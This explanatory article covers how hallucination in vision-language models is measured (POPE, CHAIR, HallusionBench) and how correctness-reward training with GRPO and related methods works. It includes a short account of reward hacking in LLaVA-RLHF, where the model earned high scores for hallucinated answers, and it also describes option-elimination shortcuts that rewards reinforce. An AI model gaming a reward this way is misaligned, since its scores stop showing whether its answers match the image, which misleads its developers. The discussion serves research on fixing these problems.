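# Correctness rewards against hallucination in vision-language models: how the training works and how its rewards are designed

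## Visual hallucination and how it is measured

A vision-language model (VLM, also called LVLM or MLLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. It hallucinates when it states something about an image that the image does not support, such as a bench that is not there or a green traffic light when the light is red. One remedy is reinforcement learning with a correctness reward. The model answers questions about images, a grader compares each answer with a stored reference answer, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. Without a clear idea of what counts as hallucination and how researchers measure it, it is hard to tell whether this training reduces hallucination or only raises the share of right answers.

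### From image to text

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design of a vision-language model. A vision encoder turns the patches of an image into lists of numbers, and a projection maps these lists into the space in which the language model represents words. The resulting visual tokens come before the question in the model's input. The language model writes its response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token from the visual tokens, the question and what it has already written.

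Nothing in this procedure forces a given word to come from the image. After "a plate of food with broccoli and a", the word "fork" is a good guess from the text alone. This example comes from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, in which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) trained two predictors to find out where such errors originate. One used only the image, and the other used only the preceding words. A captioning model had written "fork" for a photograph without one. The image predictor's top guesses were bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the language predictor ranked fork first. Captioning models that hallucinated more also made errors closer to those of the language predictor.

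The same tendency affects which objects models invent. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) studied four models on COCO, a collection of photographs labelled with 80 kinds of object. Roughly half of the invented objects were among COCO's ten most frequent. *ReactBench* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested the tendency more directly by erasing one of two objects that usually occur together, such as the wheels under a skateboard, and then asking about the missing one. Qwen3VL-32B-Instruct, an open model, got 64.5% of these questions right. In March 2026, The Decoder reported on a test that supplied no image at all, in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models still confidently described visual details in over 60% of cases.

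The other possible cause is perception. The encoder may lose a small or crowded detail, which more attention to the visual tokens cannot recover. A wrong answer looks the same in both cases, so Veikherman and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal representations. It tests whether the correct word, such as "red", ranks above its competitors in the visual tokens that cover the object. By this estimate, the model had encoded the right evidence but failed to use it in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. Because probes make mistakes, the study also gives conservative lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. The questions covered only colour, material and shape, and both models are small and no longer new, so the percentages may not carry over to fine print or crowded scenes. If most errors do come from failing to use encoded evidence, training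 could remove many of them without a better vision encoder.

### Kinds of hallucination

In an imaginary photograph, a brown dog lies under a café table, two cups stand on the table, and a sign on the wall reads CLOSED. No person, chair or laptop is in view. A model describes the photograph, "A black dog lies on a table next to three cups. A man works on a laptop behind it, below a sign that reads OPEN."

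| In the response | In the photograph | Kind of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a man, a laptop | neither is there | invented objects |
| a black dog | a brown dog | wrong attribute |
| on a table | under a table | wrong relation |
| three cups | two cups | miscount |
| a sign that reads OPEN | the sign reads CLOSED | misread text |

Researchers classify these hallucinations differently. *HalLoc* (2025) has four types: object, attribute, relation and scene, where a scene hallucination is a wrong description of the overall setting. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes inventing something from mischaracterizing something visible, and has separate classes for misread text and miscounting. *HalluScope* (2026) classifies a wrong count as an attribute error.

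A bigger difference is whether every wrong answer counts as a hallucination. A model can read two numbers off a chart correctly but add them wrongly. Benchmarks that treat any incorrect answer as a hallucination, such as ReactBench, don't distinguish this kind of error from misreading the image. A correctness reward doesn't either, since it depends only on the final answer.

### POPE: yes/no questions about objects

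Li and colleagues built POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) so that no program would have to interpret free text. Every question has the form "Is there a dog in the image?", and the model answers yes or no. Half of the questions concern objects that are present. The absent objects come from one of three sampling strategies:

- Random: any absent object, such as a giraffe for the café photograph.
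- Popular: absent objects that are frequent in the whole dataset, such as a person.
- Adversarial: absent objects that often occur together with the ones present, such as a chair beside the table.

The adversarial questions directly test the language habit. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports that the common version uses 500 images from each of three datasets and asks six questions per image for each of three strategies, for a total of 27,000 questions. Many papers use only the COCO part, which has 3,000 questions per strategy.

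Papers report accuracy and often F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). F1 overstates the performance of a model that always answers "yes". Such a model has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, so its F1 is 67% even though its accuracy is only 50%. In 2023, LLaVA answered "yes" to about 95% of the random-split questions and reached an F1 of 68.65% with an accuracy of 54.43%.

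POPE is now an easy test, and its labels are unreliable because they derive from COCO's annotations, which contain mistakes. When *RePOPE* (2025) re-annotated the images, the ranking of models shifted noticeably. *SpecLook* (2026), which presents a method for speeding up models that zoom in on parts of an image, shows how much label errors can affect a strong system's results. The system had accepted 234 answers after a single view that POPE marked wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 of these were right, 41 were removed as ambiguous, and 56 were still wrong. Bad labels probably make up a smaller share of errors in general, because the system was confident enough to stop early on these questions. Still, a gain of about a point on the original POPE is weak evidence of improvement.

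POPE also covers only the existence of objects, so four of the five rows in the table above would not affect it. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) found that a model's yes/no answers sometimes disagree with its own detailed description.

### CHAIR: invented objects in descriptions

CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018, works on descriptions. It consists of two fractions, and lower is better for both:

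$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{mentioned objects that are absent from the image}}{\text{all mentioned objects}}$$

$$\text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences that mention an absent object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

A program finds the objects by reducing each word to the singular and looking it up in a list of synonyms for the 80 COCO classes, so "player" counts as a person. An object counts as present if COCO's object labels include it or one of the human-written captions for the image mentions it. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both sources because people leave things out of captions, and the labels cover a "dining table" but not the coffee tables and side tables that people also call tables.

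The café description mentions five COCO objects: dog, table, cup, person (from "man") and laptop. Two are absent from the image, so CHAIR_i is 2/5, or 0.4. One of the description's two sentences mentions an absent object, so CHAIR_s is 1/2. Later papers usually compute CHAIR_s over whole captions instead of sentences, which would give this caption 1/1, the worst possible score. The black dog, the wrong position, the third cup and the misread sign don't affect any of these scores.

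The easiest way to get a good CHAIR score is to say very little. The caption "A dog" scores zero on both CHAIR measures. For this reason, *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also reports recall, the share of the objects in the image that the caption mentions. "A dog" has a recall of 1/3, while the longer and much worse description has a recall of 3/3.

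CHAIR scores also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt and the length of the caption. When Li and colleagues replaced "Generate a short caption of the image" with "Provide a brief description of the given image", the share of LLaVA's captions with an invented object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. MiniGPT-4's share rose from 9.5% to 31.5%, and its captions became almost five times as long. Two CHAIR scores are therefore comparable only if the prompt and the length limit match. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, uses the prompt "Please help me describe the image in detail" and allows 512 tokens.

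*Reasoning Matters* (Kong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured hallucination in four 7-billion-parameter models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Between 30.7% and 36.7% of the responses contained at least one invented object, although only 7.3% to 7.6% of all mentioned objects were invented.

### HallusionBench: the same question on an edited image

*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) was designed to distinguish answers based on the image from answers based on memory. It has 1,129 yes/no questions on 346 images. Experts edited 181 of the images by hand, for example by changing the figures in a chart. About half of the questions make no sense without an image. The rest, such as whether New Mexico is larger than Texas, have answers that a model might already know, and the image adds to that knowledge or contradicts it. Some questions come without an image, and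 for these "uncertain" is an acceptable answer. GPT-4 compares each response with the reference answer.

There are three accuracy measures. Plain accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. Figure accuracy is the share of images for which it answers every question correctly. Question-pair accuracy, the most informative of the three, is the share of questions that it answers correctly on every version of the image. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for the original chart and "no" for the edited one. A model that answers from memory gives the same answer both times, so it scores 50% on plain accuracy and zero on question-pair accuracy. GPT-4V, the best model of 2023, reached 31.42% on question-pair accuracy.

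HallusionBench covers more kinds of images than the other two measures, including charts, tables, maps and optical illusions. This breadth makes its scores harder to interpret, because some questions require geometry or arithmetic, and a model can get them wrong even when it reads the image correctly. A higher score after training may mean fewer hallucinations or better mathematics. Every question has a yes-or-no answer, so the benchmark doesn't measure what a model invents when it describes an image freely.

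### Current models

Vision-language models still hallucinate, and questions with a false premise can trigger it. In an example from Sun and colleagues, LLaVA was asked the gender of the person riding a motorcycle and answered that it was a woman, though nobody was on the motorcycle. *KnowHal* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on questions of this type in August 2026. The best model, Qwen-VL-Max, handled 57.6% of them correctly, and GPT-5.6-sol handled 30.6%. The questions are designed to mislead, and a quarter of them require encyclopedic knowledge about the thing depicted, so these figures do not measure the error rate in ordinary use. The test did not include GPT-6 or Gemini 4.

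### From human preferences to known answers

The first attempt to reduce hallucination with reinforcement learning relied on human judgement. For LLaVA-RLHF (2023), Sun and colleagues showed crowdworkers an image with two responses and asked them which one was more hallucinated. They collected 10,000 comparisons for about 3,000 dollars and used them to train a reward model, a second network that gives any response a score. They trained it to minimize $-\log \sigma(r_{+} - r_{-})$, where $r_{+}$ and $r_{-}$ are the scores of the preferred and the rejected response and $\sigma$ turns their difference into a probability. They then used reinforcement learning to train the vision-language model to produce responses with high scores.

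The weak part was the reward model. It started from a vision-language model that itself hallucinated, so it sometimes missed hallucinations, as crowdworkers also can. The model in training could then get high scores for responses that contained them. This is reward hacking, in which the score rises but the responses do not get better. Sun and colleagues therefore gave the reward model facts along with the response. For COCO images, it received five human-written captions, and for some other questions, it received annotators' explanations of the right answer. Where the training data included the correct answer to a yes/no or multiple-choice question, they also penalized any other answer. They penalized length too, because longer responses contained more hallucinations. The resulting model scored 60% higher than the other models they tested on MMHal-Bench, their own set of 96 open-ended questions.

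More precise feedback helped more than additional comparisons. *RLHF-V* (Yu et al., 2024) used 1,400 samples in which people had corrected the responses, and cut its base model's hallucination rate by 34.8%, a better result than LLaVA-RLHF achieved with 10,000 comparisons.

Preference optimization trains directly on stored pairs of a better and a worse response, without a separate reward model. *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-Tuning* (Zhou et al., 2024) produced the worse responses by having GPT-4V insert plausible hallucinations or by distorting the image. Because the pairs are made before training starts, they may not contain the mistakes the model makes later, whereas reinforcement learning scores responses the model has just generated.

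Training with correctness rewards still uses fresh responses from the model, but scores them by comparing them with a known answer instead of using a learned score. LLaVA-RLHF used this comparison only in a minor role.

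## How a correctness reward updates the model

Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) because a grader can check every answer against a reference answer. Most versions for vision-language models use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a similar method. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for a text-only model that solved mathematics problems, and the method needed little change for images. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *HopChain* that the main difference is that the model receives an image along with the question.

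### One training step

Suppose a training photograph shows a woman at a bus stop under a blue umbrella. The question is "What colour is the umbrella?" and the reference answer is "blue". One training step then goes as follows:

1. The training program draws the image, the question and the reference answer from the training set, together with a batch of other examples.
2. The model receives the image and the question, but not the reference answer, and writes a group of responses, here eight. It picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the responses differ.
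3. The program extracts the final answer from each response, usually from a marked place at the end.
4. A grader compares each final answer with "blue" and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
5. The program turns the eight rewards into eight advantages, which express how much better or worse each response did than the rest of the group.
6. An update to the parameters makes the tokens of responses with a positive advantage more likely and those of responses with a negative advantage less likely.

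The next step uses new responses from the updated model. Generating these responses takes much longer than grading them, which slows training. *Infi-MMR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on batches of 256 questions with 16 responses each, or 4,096 responses per batch.

The goal of all this is a high average reward. Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, an open training recipe for vision-language models, state this as a formal objective. For a training set of $N$ examples, it amounts to maximizing

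$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ \sum_{y}\ \pi_\theta(y\mid v_n,q_n)\,R(a,y_n^*)$$

Here $v_n$ is the image of example $n$, $q_n$ its question and $y_n^*$ its reference answer. The inner sum runs over every possible response $y$, which consists of written reasoning $z$ and a final answer $a$. The model with parameters $\theta$ gives each response a probability $\pi_\theta$, and $R$ is the reward for its final answer. With rewards of 1 and 0, the average reward is the model's accuracy on the training questions. $R$ does not depend on the reasoning $z$, so a false statement about the image in $z$ does not lower the reward if the final answer is right.

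Training cannot trace the reward back through the grader, because the grader is a separate program that only returns a number. An old method called REINFORCE gets around this. It needs only the gradient of the response's log-probability, meaning the direction in which to change the parameters to make that response more likely:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid v,q)\big]$$

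$J$ is the average reward from the objective, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples and sampled responses, $y$ is the whole response to an image $v$ and a question $q$, and $b$ is a baseline. If $b$ is 0, the update makes right responses more likely, and wrong ones have no effect. If $b$ is near the usual reward for the question, the update also makes wrong responses less likely. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Back to Basics* that a suitable baseline makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average direction.

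Methods differ mainly in where they get $b$. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the standard choice before GRPO, trains a second network to predict the reward. This network is usually about as large as the model itself (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*). GRPO needs no second network because it uses the group's average reward as the baseline.

### From rewards to advantages

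GRPO computes the advantage of response $i$ in a group of $G$ responses as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the response's reward, $m$ is the mean of the group's $G$ rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation. Suppose that two of the eight responses say "blue" and the other six say "black" or "grey". The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The standard deviation, in the form that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give in *MIRL*, is

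$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{8}\left(2\times 0.75^2 + 6\times 0.25^2\right)} = 0.433$$

Each right response therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero, as they always do. The same calculation for other groups of eight shows how the size of the push depends on the success rate:

| Right responses out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
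| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

Responses with the rarer outcome always get the larger advantage, whether positive or negative. If the model correctly calls the umbrella blue in seven of eight responses and calls it black in the other, the incorrect response gets an advantage of −2.65.

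*DAPO* (2025), which presents a popular variant of GRPO, uses a reward of −1 instead of 0 for a wrong answer. This doesn't change the advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards. A penalty for wrong answers has an effect only if responses can also get a third reward value.

### The clipped objective

Each batch of responses is costly, so many systems use it for several updates. In *DAPO*'s experiments, for instance, every batch served for 16. After the first update, however, the responses come from a slightly outdated version of the model. GRPO therefore limits how much the model can gain from changing any one token's probability. For each token, it computes the value

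$$\ell_{i,t}=\min\big[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t})\,A_i\big]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

with

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid v,q,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_{i,t}\mid v,q,y_{i,<t})}$$

GRPO averages these values over the tokens of each response, then over the responses in the group and the questions in the batch, and the update raises the result. Software usually minimizes the negative of this average and calls it the loss. The symbols have the following meanings:

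- $y_{i,t}$ is token number $t$ of response $i$, and $y_{i,<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it.
- $\theta_{\text{old}}$ are the parameters that produced the responses, and $\theta$ are the parameters in training.
- $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it.
- The clip function replaces any $\rho_{i,t}$ outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest end of the range. A common value of $\varepsilon$ is 0.2.
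- $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model, usually the model before training. $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty.

If the token "blue" had a probability of 0.25 in a right response, the objective rewards raising it only as far as 0.30 (1.2 times 0.25). If "black" had a probability of 0.50 in a wrong response, the objective gives no further reward for lowering it below 0.40 (0.8 times 0.50). At the first update on a batch, every $\rho_{i,t}$ equals 1, so the clip has no effect. The next batch starts from the new probabilities, so they can still change a lot over many steps.

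The penalty on $D_{\text{KL}}$ has become optional. *DeepSeekMath* used it with $\beta$ = 0.04, and Liu and colleagues kept it to keep the model from forgetting other skills. *DAPO* dropped it on the grounds that a model must move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning, and Sarch and colleagues also left it out. Without the penalty, no term in the objective keeps the model's descriptions of images close to what they were before training.

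### Groups without signal

When all eight responses are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The question then adds nothing to the update apart from any $D_{\text{KL}}$ penalty, even though the system used compute to generate eight responses.

How often this happens depends on the model's success rate $p$ for the question. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) analyses this case. If responses are independent, a group of $G$ responses is uniform with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, that is 0.8% when the model gets the question right half the time, 10% at a success rate of 25%, and 66% at 5% or 95%. Once the success rate falls below about 8%, most groups are uniform. Larger groups are uniform less often, but with 16 responses the probability at a success rate of 5% is still 44%.

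Uniform groups are common in vision-language training. *Skywork R1V2* (2025) reports that the share of samples with a non-zero advantage fell from about 60% at the start of training to under 40% later. *VL-Rethinker* (2025) attributes such declines to the model becoming more consistent in both its right and wrong answers, and finds that the shrinking supply of useful questions made training unstable. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that, in text models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, a high share of batches without an effective gradient strongly predicted that training would stagnate.

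The best training questions are therefore those that the model sometimes gets right. There are several ways to find them:

- He, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VisPlay*, select questions before training. Their system has no reference answers, so it takes the most frequent of the model's own answers as the target and keeps a question only if between 25% and 75% of the responses agree with it.
- *DAPO* filters during training. It discards uniform groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. In its experiments on competition mathematics, adding this step raised the score from 42 to 50, more than any other single change.
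- *Skywork R1V2* stores samples with non-zero advantages and uses them again later.
- Wang and colleagues generate questions with a wide range of difficulty. Two models of very different size, with 35 and 397 billion parameters, each solved more than half of these questions in some attempts but not in others.

In all four approaches, a correctness reward can correct a hallucination only if the model sometimes avoids it. If the model calls the umbrella black in every response, GRPO has no better response to reinforce, and a filter that keeps only mixed groups removes the question. Errors that come from strong language habits, such as mentioning a fork beside every plate, may well be among the most consistent, and so among the hardest to correct in this way.

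### The same advantage for every token

The advantage $A_i$ in the objective has no token index, so every token in a response gets the same value, whether it belongs to the final answer, a correct observation or an invention. Suppose one of the two right responses reads, "A woman is waiting with her dog. Her umbrella is blue," but there is no dog in the photograph. The grader checks only "blue", so "dog" also gets an advantage of +1.73, and the update makes the invention more likely.

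Wrong responses count too, so training does not steadily increase the number of invented dogs. Suppose the dog appears in one of the two right responses and in three of the six wrong ones, and all responses are equally long. The pushes on the dog are then +1.73 once and −0.58 three times, which add up to zero. If the dog appears in both right responses and in three wrong ones, the total is +1.73. If it appears only in the three wrong ones, the total is −1.73. The total depends on whether the invention tends to occur together with right answers. The reward pushes a detail unrelated to the question up in some groups and down in others, and on average neither removes it nor encourages it.

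Training does discourage mistakes that lead to wrong answers. If the model misreads a number on a chart and then calculates with it, the misreading will mostly occur in wrong responses, so it will become rarer. But Zhang and colleagues point out that a reward of 0 doesn't show whether the model misperceived the image or reasoned badly from a correct description, so the update discourages both parts of the response. *AVATAR* (2025) describes the same problem for models that reason about video and sound.

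One remedy is to ask questions whose answers depend on more of the image. Wang and colleagues built chained questions, in which the model has to find one object to identify the next, ending in a number. A correct final number usually requires correct intermediate steps. When they replaced the full chains with half-length chains, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 70.4 to 66.7, and with single-step questions to 64.3. Another remedy is to give separate credit to the description or to individual tokens, which requires more than a reference answer.

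### Format rewards

The grader can only work if the program finds the final answer. Most systems therefore tell the model to put its reasoning between a pair of tags and its answer in a marked place, and they add a small reward for doing so. Liu and colleagues use

$$R_{\text{total}} = 0.1\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.9\,R_{\text{acc}}$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response follows the required structure and $R_{\text{acc}}$ is the correctness reward. They grade correctness only if the format is valid. A malformed response gets 0 even if it contains the right answer, a well-formed wrong one gets 0.1 and a well-formed right one gets 1. Their reason is that the model should first learn to produce well-formed responses and then work on accuracy. The rule also spares the program from guessing which part of a malformed response is the answer.

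Sarch and colleagues use weights of 0.2 for format and 0.8 for correctness. For questions with short, definite answers, they require exactly one boxed final answer and halve the format reward otherwise.

Even with a small weight, the format reward can produce large advantages, because the advantage depends only on differences within the group. Suppose all eight responses are wrong, but six are well-formed and two are not. Under the rule of Liu and colleagues, the six get a reward of 0.1 and the two get 0. The mean is 0.075 and the standard deviation is 0.043, so the well-formed responses get an advantage of +0.58 and the malformed ones get −1.73. These advantages are as large as those for right and wrong colours in the umbrella example. Early in training, the model learns formatting from a group like this and nothing about the image. Later, when every response is well-formed, the format reward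 is the same for the whole group and no longer affects the advantages.

### DAPO, GSPO and RLOO

DAPO keeps GRPO's advantages. Besides discarding uniform groups, it makes three changes:

- It raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28. With the lower limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 can gain only up to 0.012 from one batch, which makes it hard for the model to take up a rare but useful word.
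- It penalizes responses that approach or exceed the maximum length.
- It averages over all tokens in the group instead of averaging within each response first. In GRPO, a token in a 200-token response counts half as much as one in a 100-token response, so long, rambling errors get only a weak penalty per token. As *HISPO* (2026) notes, DAPO's averaging gives longer responses more total influence on the update.

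GSPO (group sequence policy optimization) replaces the per-token ratios $\rho_{i,t}$ with one ratio for the whole response, adjusted for its length, and clips the response as a unit. Zheng and colleagues argue that because the reward applies to the whole response, the correction for outdated samples should too. They found that per-token ratios add noise, which can make training collapse in large models.

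RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts the average reward of the other responses from each response's reward and does not divide by the standard deviation. In the umbrella example, a right response gets 1 − 1/7 = +0.86 and a wrong one gets 0 − 2/7 = −0.29. Ahmadian and colleagues also treat the whole response as a single action. In their experiments with learned rewards based on human preferences, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm.

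These changes can matter a lot for long mathematical reasoning. DAPO's additions raised a text model's score on the AIME 2024 competition from 30 to 50. On images, the differences seem small. Sarch and colleagues trained the same vision-language model with each of three algorithms for a quarter of their usual run and got average scores of 54.3 with GRPO, 54.3 with DAPO and 54.7 with GSPO. The model's outputs stayed most varied with GSPO and least varied with DAPO, even though DAPO's higher clipping limit is supposed to preserve variety. All three algorithms give every token in a response the same advantage, so none of them solves the problem of the invented dog.

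### Comparison with supervised fine-tuning

The same images, questions and reference answers can also be used for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the reference answer token by token. Every token of the answer has the same positive weight, and the training does not use the model's own mistakes.

Sarch and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in both ways on their set of 600,000 examples. They then tested the results on 30 benchmarks:

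| Benchmarks | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charts and text in images | 57.6 | 52.5 | 61.9 |
| Science and mathematics | 41.0 | 40.1 | 46.7 |
| Space and action | 55.1 | 58.1 | 59.4 |
| Knowledge and recognition | 49.4 | 50.8 | 53.5 |
| Locating, counting and searching | 50.1 | 52.7 | 55.0 |
| Captions and instructions | 64.8 | 64.1 | 70.6 |
| Overall average | 52.4 | 52.8 | 57.2 |

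Reinforcement learning improved all six categories, while supervised training made three worse and barely changed the average. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the supervised model learned to answer directly while the other model learned to reason in writing first. Some of the 4.4-point gap may come from the reasoning. The gap is large for charts and for science and mathematics, where intermediate steps should help. It is only 1.3 points for space and action, yet in a separate experiment with a newer model, training on this category produced the longest reasoning, at almost 2,000 words per response. The 30 benchmarks don't include POPE, CHAIR or HallusionBench, so the results measure accuracy rather than hallucination itself.

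*DeepSeekMath* offers a closer comparison, though only for text. All of its models wrote out their reasoning. One method sampled responses from the model before training, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned on them. Sampling fresh responses from the model as it trained worked clearly better, and GRPO, which also makes poor responses less likely, worked better still. GRPO used a learned reward model in this test, so its advantage may partly come from scores that are finer than right or wrong.

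In the same experiments, reinforcement learning made the majority answer among several attempts right more often, but it did not raise the share of problems with at least one right attempt. This indicates that the model had become better at choosing answers it could already produce. That could be enough to fix errors like those that Veikherman and colleagues studied, in which the model had encoded the right colour but failed to use it. It would not recover a detail that the vision encoder had lost.

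## Multiple-choice targets compared with free-form targets

A training set can include the umbrella question in two forms. The multiple-choice form lists options, such as A. black, B. blue, C. grey and D. red, and the reference answer is the letter B. The free-form version lists no options, and the reference answer is the word "blue". The GRPO update works the same way for both, but a model can choose the letter B in ways unrelated to the umbrella, and the reward reinforces those ways of answering too.

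### The case for options

For multiple-choice questions, the grader used by Sarch and colleagues extracts a single letter from the response and compares it with the stored one. This check takes almost no computation and always gives the same response the same reward, and confident wording can't make a wrong letter count as correct. A free-form grader has to decide whether "navy" or "bluish grey" counts as blue, and if the grader is itself a language model, the phrasing of the response can affect its judgment.

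Multiple-choice questions are also easy to find. Liu, Li and colleagues report in *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) that such questions make up 43% of the training data for Mixed-R1, 45% for VL-Rethinker and 80% for R1-OneVision, three open vision-language models trained to reason.

In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue that a good distractor, or wrong option, draws out a specific confusion so that training can penalize it. If a model tends to mistake dark blue for black, for example, including "black" as an option makes that mistake more likely. Developers lose this benefit when they convert multiple-choice questions to free form or discard them. According to Guo and colleagues, the teams behind the reasoning models Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5 did one or the other because they considered the multiple-choice format harmful.

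### The cost of guessing

Suppose a model sees the answer in the image with probability $p$ and otherwise picks one of $K$ options at random. Its chance of a reward is

$$p+\frac{1-p}{K}$$

The second term is luck. As a share of all rewarded responses, it comes to

$$\frac{(1-p)/K}{p+(1-p)/K}=\frac{1-p}{1+(K-1)\,p}$$

At $p$ = 0.4 with four options, the model gets a reward 55% of the time, and 27% of the rewarded responses are lucky guesses. With two options, it gets a reward 70% of the time, and the lucky share is 43%. The share is highest for the questions that the model finds hardest:

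| Model sees the answer | Lucky share, 2 options | 4 options | 10 options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% of the time | 82% | 69% | 47% |
| 40% of the time | 43% | 27% | 13% |
| 80% of the time | 11% | 6% | 2% |

In GRPO, a correct guess gets the same advantage as a correct answer based on the image, if both are in the same group. If a model can't see the colour of an umbrella and gives eight wrong answers to a free-form question about it, all eight advantages are zero and the answers have no effect on the update. With four options, an average of two in eight guesses are correct, and when exactly two are, each gets an advantage of +1.73. Only about 10% of such groups have eight equal rewards, so a filter like DAPO's, which removes those groups, keeps most of the guessed answers in training.

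Random luck mostly adds noise, though, because it favours no particular kind of guess, and the updates to guessed responses cancel out over many groups. A response based on the image earns 1 and a guess earns $1/K$ on average, so the difference between them shrinks from 1 to 0.75 with four options and to 0.5 with two. The model still learns to use the image, but the smaller difference slows learning.

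Shortcuts that beat chance do more damage, because they work consistently and the update therefore strengthens them. Guo and colleagues separate the two effects. For responses with faulty reasoning, they write the probability of choosing the right option anyway as

$$(1-\lambda)\,s+\frac{\lambda}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of options, $\lambda$ is the weight of random guessing and $s$ is the model's tendency to prefer the right option for some other reason. Adding options lowers only the term $\lambda/n$. Lowering $s$ takes better distractors.

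They also measured how often sampled responses to text questions reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. A language model judged the responses, and people checked its judgments. The rate was 24.1% with two options and 9.5% with ten. On a different set of questions, replacing weak distractors with strong ones cut the rate from 26.0% to 11.0%.

### Elimination

Suppose the question about the bus stop is "What is the woman holding?" and the options are an umbrella, a surfboard, a trombone and a ladder. A model can answer correctly without the photograph by ruling out what people rarely hold at bus stops. The reward then strengthens the model's reliance on which things usually appear together, which also makes models write "fork" when they see a plate, whether or not a fork is there.

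Guo and colleagues cut ten-option text questions down to two options, the correct answer and one distractor. The distractor was either random, the one a model chose most often (the strongest), or the one it chose least often (the weakest). They trained models on the two-option questions and tested them on questions with all ten options. Qwen2-7B scored 39.9% after training with the weakest distractors, 46.7% with random ones and 47.0% with the strongest. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.4%, 52.4% and 53.2%, respectively. So avoiding weak distractors matters much more than finding the strongest ones. With weak distractors, the models soon answered many questions correctly on every attempt, and their responses got shorter.

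Models did best when the training and test questions had the same number of options, and did worse as the difference grew. So part of what a model learns from multiple-choice questions is specific to the format of the option list.

### Letters and positions

Some models favour answer options in certain positions. In *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (2025), shuffling the options of a visual benchmark lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 43.37% to 37.50%. After reinforcement learning, shuffling lowered the same model's accuracy only from 46.25% to 44.52%. It did not lower the accuracy of Llama 3.2-Vision without reinforcement learning. This bias therefore differs between models, and reinforcement learning does not always make it worse.

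The letter a model chooses can also be inconsistent with its reasoning. In *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) kept a model's written reasoning, shuffled the options and asked it to choose again. On MMVU, a video benchmark, a model with supervised training gave the same answer in only 31.4% of cases. GRPO raised this to 49.8%. One cause is reasoning that ends with a phrase like "thus the answer is (C)", because (C) is a different option after the shuffle.

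They then added a reward that is highest when the choices before and after shuffling agree and are both right. This raised the share of stable answers on MMVU to 74.6%. It also improved average accuracy over plain GRPO by 2.2 points on three video benchmarks and 1.5 points on two mathematical ones. The method requires a second, short generation for every response.

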